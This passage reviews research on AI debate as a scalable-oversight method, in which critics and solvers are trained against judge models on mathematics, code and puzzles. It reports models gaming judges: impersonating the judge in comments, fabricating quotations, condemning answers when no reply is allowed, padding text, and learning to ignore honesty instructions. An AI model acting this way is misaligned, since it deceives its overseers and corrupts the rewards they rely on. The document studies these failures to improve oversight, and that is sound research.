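The learner without a critic won crudely, by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The learner with a critic wrote no such comments late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

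Some of the stability may have come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debates, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so each step pushed the solver less towards the judge's weaknesses. Slower training doesn't readily explain the higher peak, though. Later solvers and critics also stopped clearly improving against earlier opponents after about 40% of the steps, so the debates seem to have settled before training ended. A run without a critic at the same reduced learning rate would separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

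Kenton and colleagues also found evidence that persuasion carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. With gold rewards, the learner received much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but this gap was much smaller with a judge's rewards. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the gap grew a lot with gold rewards but only a little with the judge's.

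### Weaker judges and unruly critics

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This made it unlikely to solve the problems itself, so having it answer before judging would have helped little. They compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic whose objections the solver could rebut. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for the longest time with the rebuttal and the shortest without a critic. With the rebuttal, the solver's accuracy was nearly as high as with a critic and the stronger judge. The rebuttal brought no advantage when the judge was stronger.

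The arguments were often bad. Without a rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge, making up quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues found the better verdicts mildly encouraging but the behaviour disappointing. So an exchange can help train the solver even when neither side argues honestly.

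Instructions to be honest had little effect. Most of the critics were told to confirm right solutions and raise only serious flaws, but late in training they rarely conceded that a solution was right. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, the reward trained it to ignore that instruction too, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

The word limit mattered much more. In early runs without it, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though at 150 the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. However, a critic with only 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

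A separate test suggests that finding a mistake is easier than convincing the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues used gold labels to train a critic to say whether solutions were right, and it learned reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change. The judge's task was also hard because it had to rule on the final answer, so even if it accepted an objection to one step, it still had to work out whether the answer was wrong.

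### When the critic wins by exploiting the judge

Wells and others (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics, and the critic learned to exploit the judge. It criticized solutions harshly whether or not they contained mistakes. In a longer version of the debate, it agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising.

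These results are compatible because training compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the critic's attacks lower the acceptance rate from 90% to 40% for right solutions and from 30% to 10% for wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are right, the verdicts' agreement with the gold labels falls from 86% to 50%. But right solutions are still more likely to pass than wrong ones, so the reward still favours getting the answer right. The danger is that the critic keeps improving until both are equally likely to pass.

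Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the choice of problems. The model that Wells and others trained could already solve most of the problems they used, and they had restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The model may also have had little left to learn about finding real mistakes, in which case the critic could more easily increase its reward by inventing them. The word limit is another likely cause. Giving the critic the last word can't explain the difference by itself, because Kenton and colleagues also did this in their main experiment. Each result comes from only a few training runs, so chance could also have contributed.

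### When a critic gives the judge something to use

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. They tested five pairs of models without training any of them. In each pair, the larger model wrote answers and critiques, and the smaller one judged whether the answers were right. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. In the comparison condition, the larger model argued for its answer and there was no critic.

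The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for identifying right answers and for identifying wrong ones. The table's last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking.

| Critic and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve | Change in macro-F1 with critic | Verdicts with own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
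| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic therefore helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more cautious. Two of these judges could solve few of the puzzles, so they would have done badly if they had needed to answer first. They could still check an objection, for example by testing a proposed rule against one of the grids.

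Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and if the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because both conditions failed together, we can't tell from five pairs how much each one matters. The gain also depended on how the prompt was worded. With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

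Each of the five pairs came from a single model family or developer. A discussion of the study, *When does debate help a weak judge*, raises the possibility that a critic from the same family as the judge overlooks the same errors. A critic from another family might find different errors.

The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. Rebuttals did help the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, but the critics there had learned to attack almost everything. The critics here were free to agree with the answer and hadn't been trained to win the judge's approval, so the solver had fewer false accusations to rebut. The study shows that a good second opinion helps a judge, but it doesn't test whether the opinion stays good once the critic is rewarded for winning.

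### Fixed critics and trained critics

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* examines the effect of stronger selection without training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers could then select the solution that the judge scored highest, with critiques either chosen at random or selected to be the most damaging. The main test used 28 questions on programming, puzzles and formal proofs.

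With no critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on the programming questions. Adding a critic prevented this. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy, though the test had so few questions that it could have missed a small effect.

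This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, in which critics that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic. But the two methods place different demands on the critic. Best-of-n selection chooses among solutions the model already writes, and an ordinary critic can catch many of the mistakes in them. Training can produce solutions with mistakes that a fixed critic misses, and the learner can then exploit the critic like any other rater. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that best-of-n can't reveal tricks that a learner picks up on one question and applies to all the others.

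### Whether the truth is easier to defend

Debate was originally expected to reward honesty because a true claim should be easier to defend than a false one. Khan and others (2024) found support for this in debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. As debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew, and judges became more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar benefit from training debaters on questions about long texts.

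In such debates, the judge lacks information that the debaters have. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on these experiments, describes debates about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, from which the debaters can show the judge quotations certified as real. A debater with the right answer will usually find better quotations. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage of debate weakens when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from finding evidence. In mathematics, the judge has the whole problem and lacks only the ability to solve it. The link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges has not held up in tests of that kind.

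Rewards designed to favour the truth may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in a game where an estimator evaluates competing provers. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and used long texts with checkable answers, but still report that the incentives were misaligned.

The certified quotations help because neither debater can fake them. Test results could do the same in a debate about code, and a calculator could in a dispute over a sum. These checks would limit what a critic could invent, but they wouldn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the answer or whether the calculation was the right one to do.
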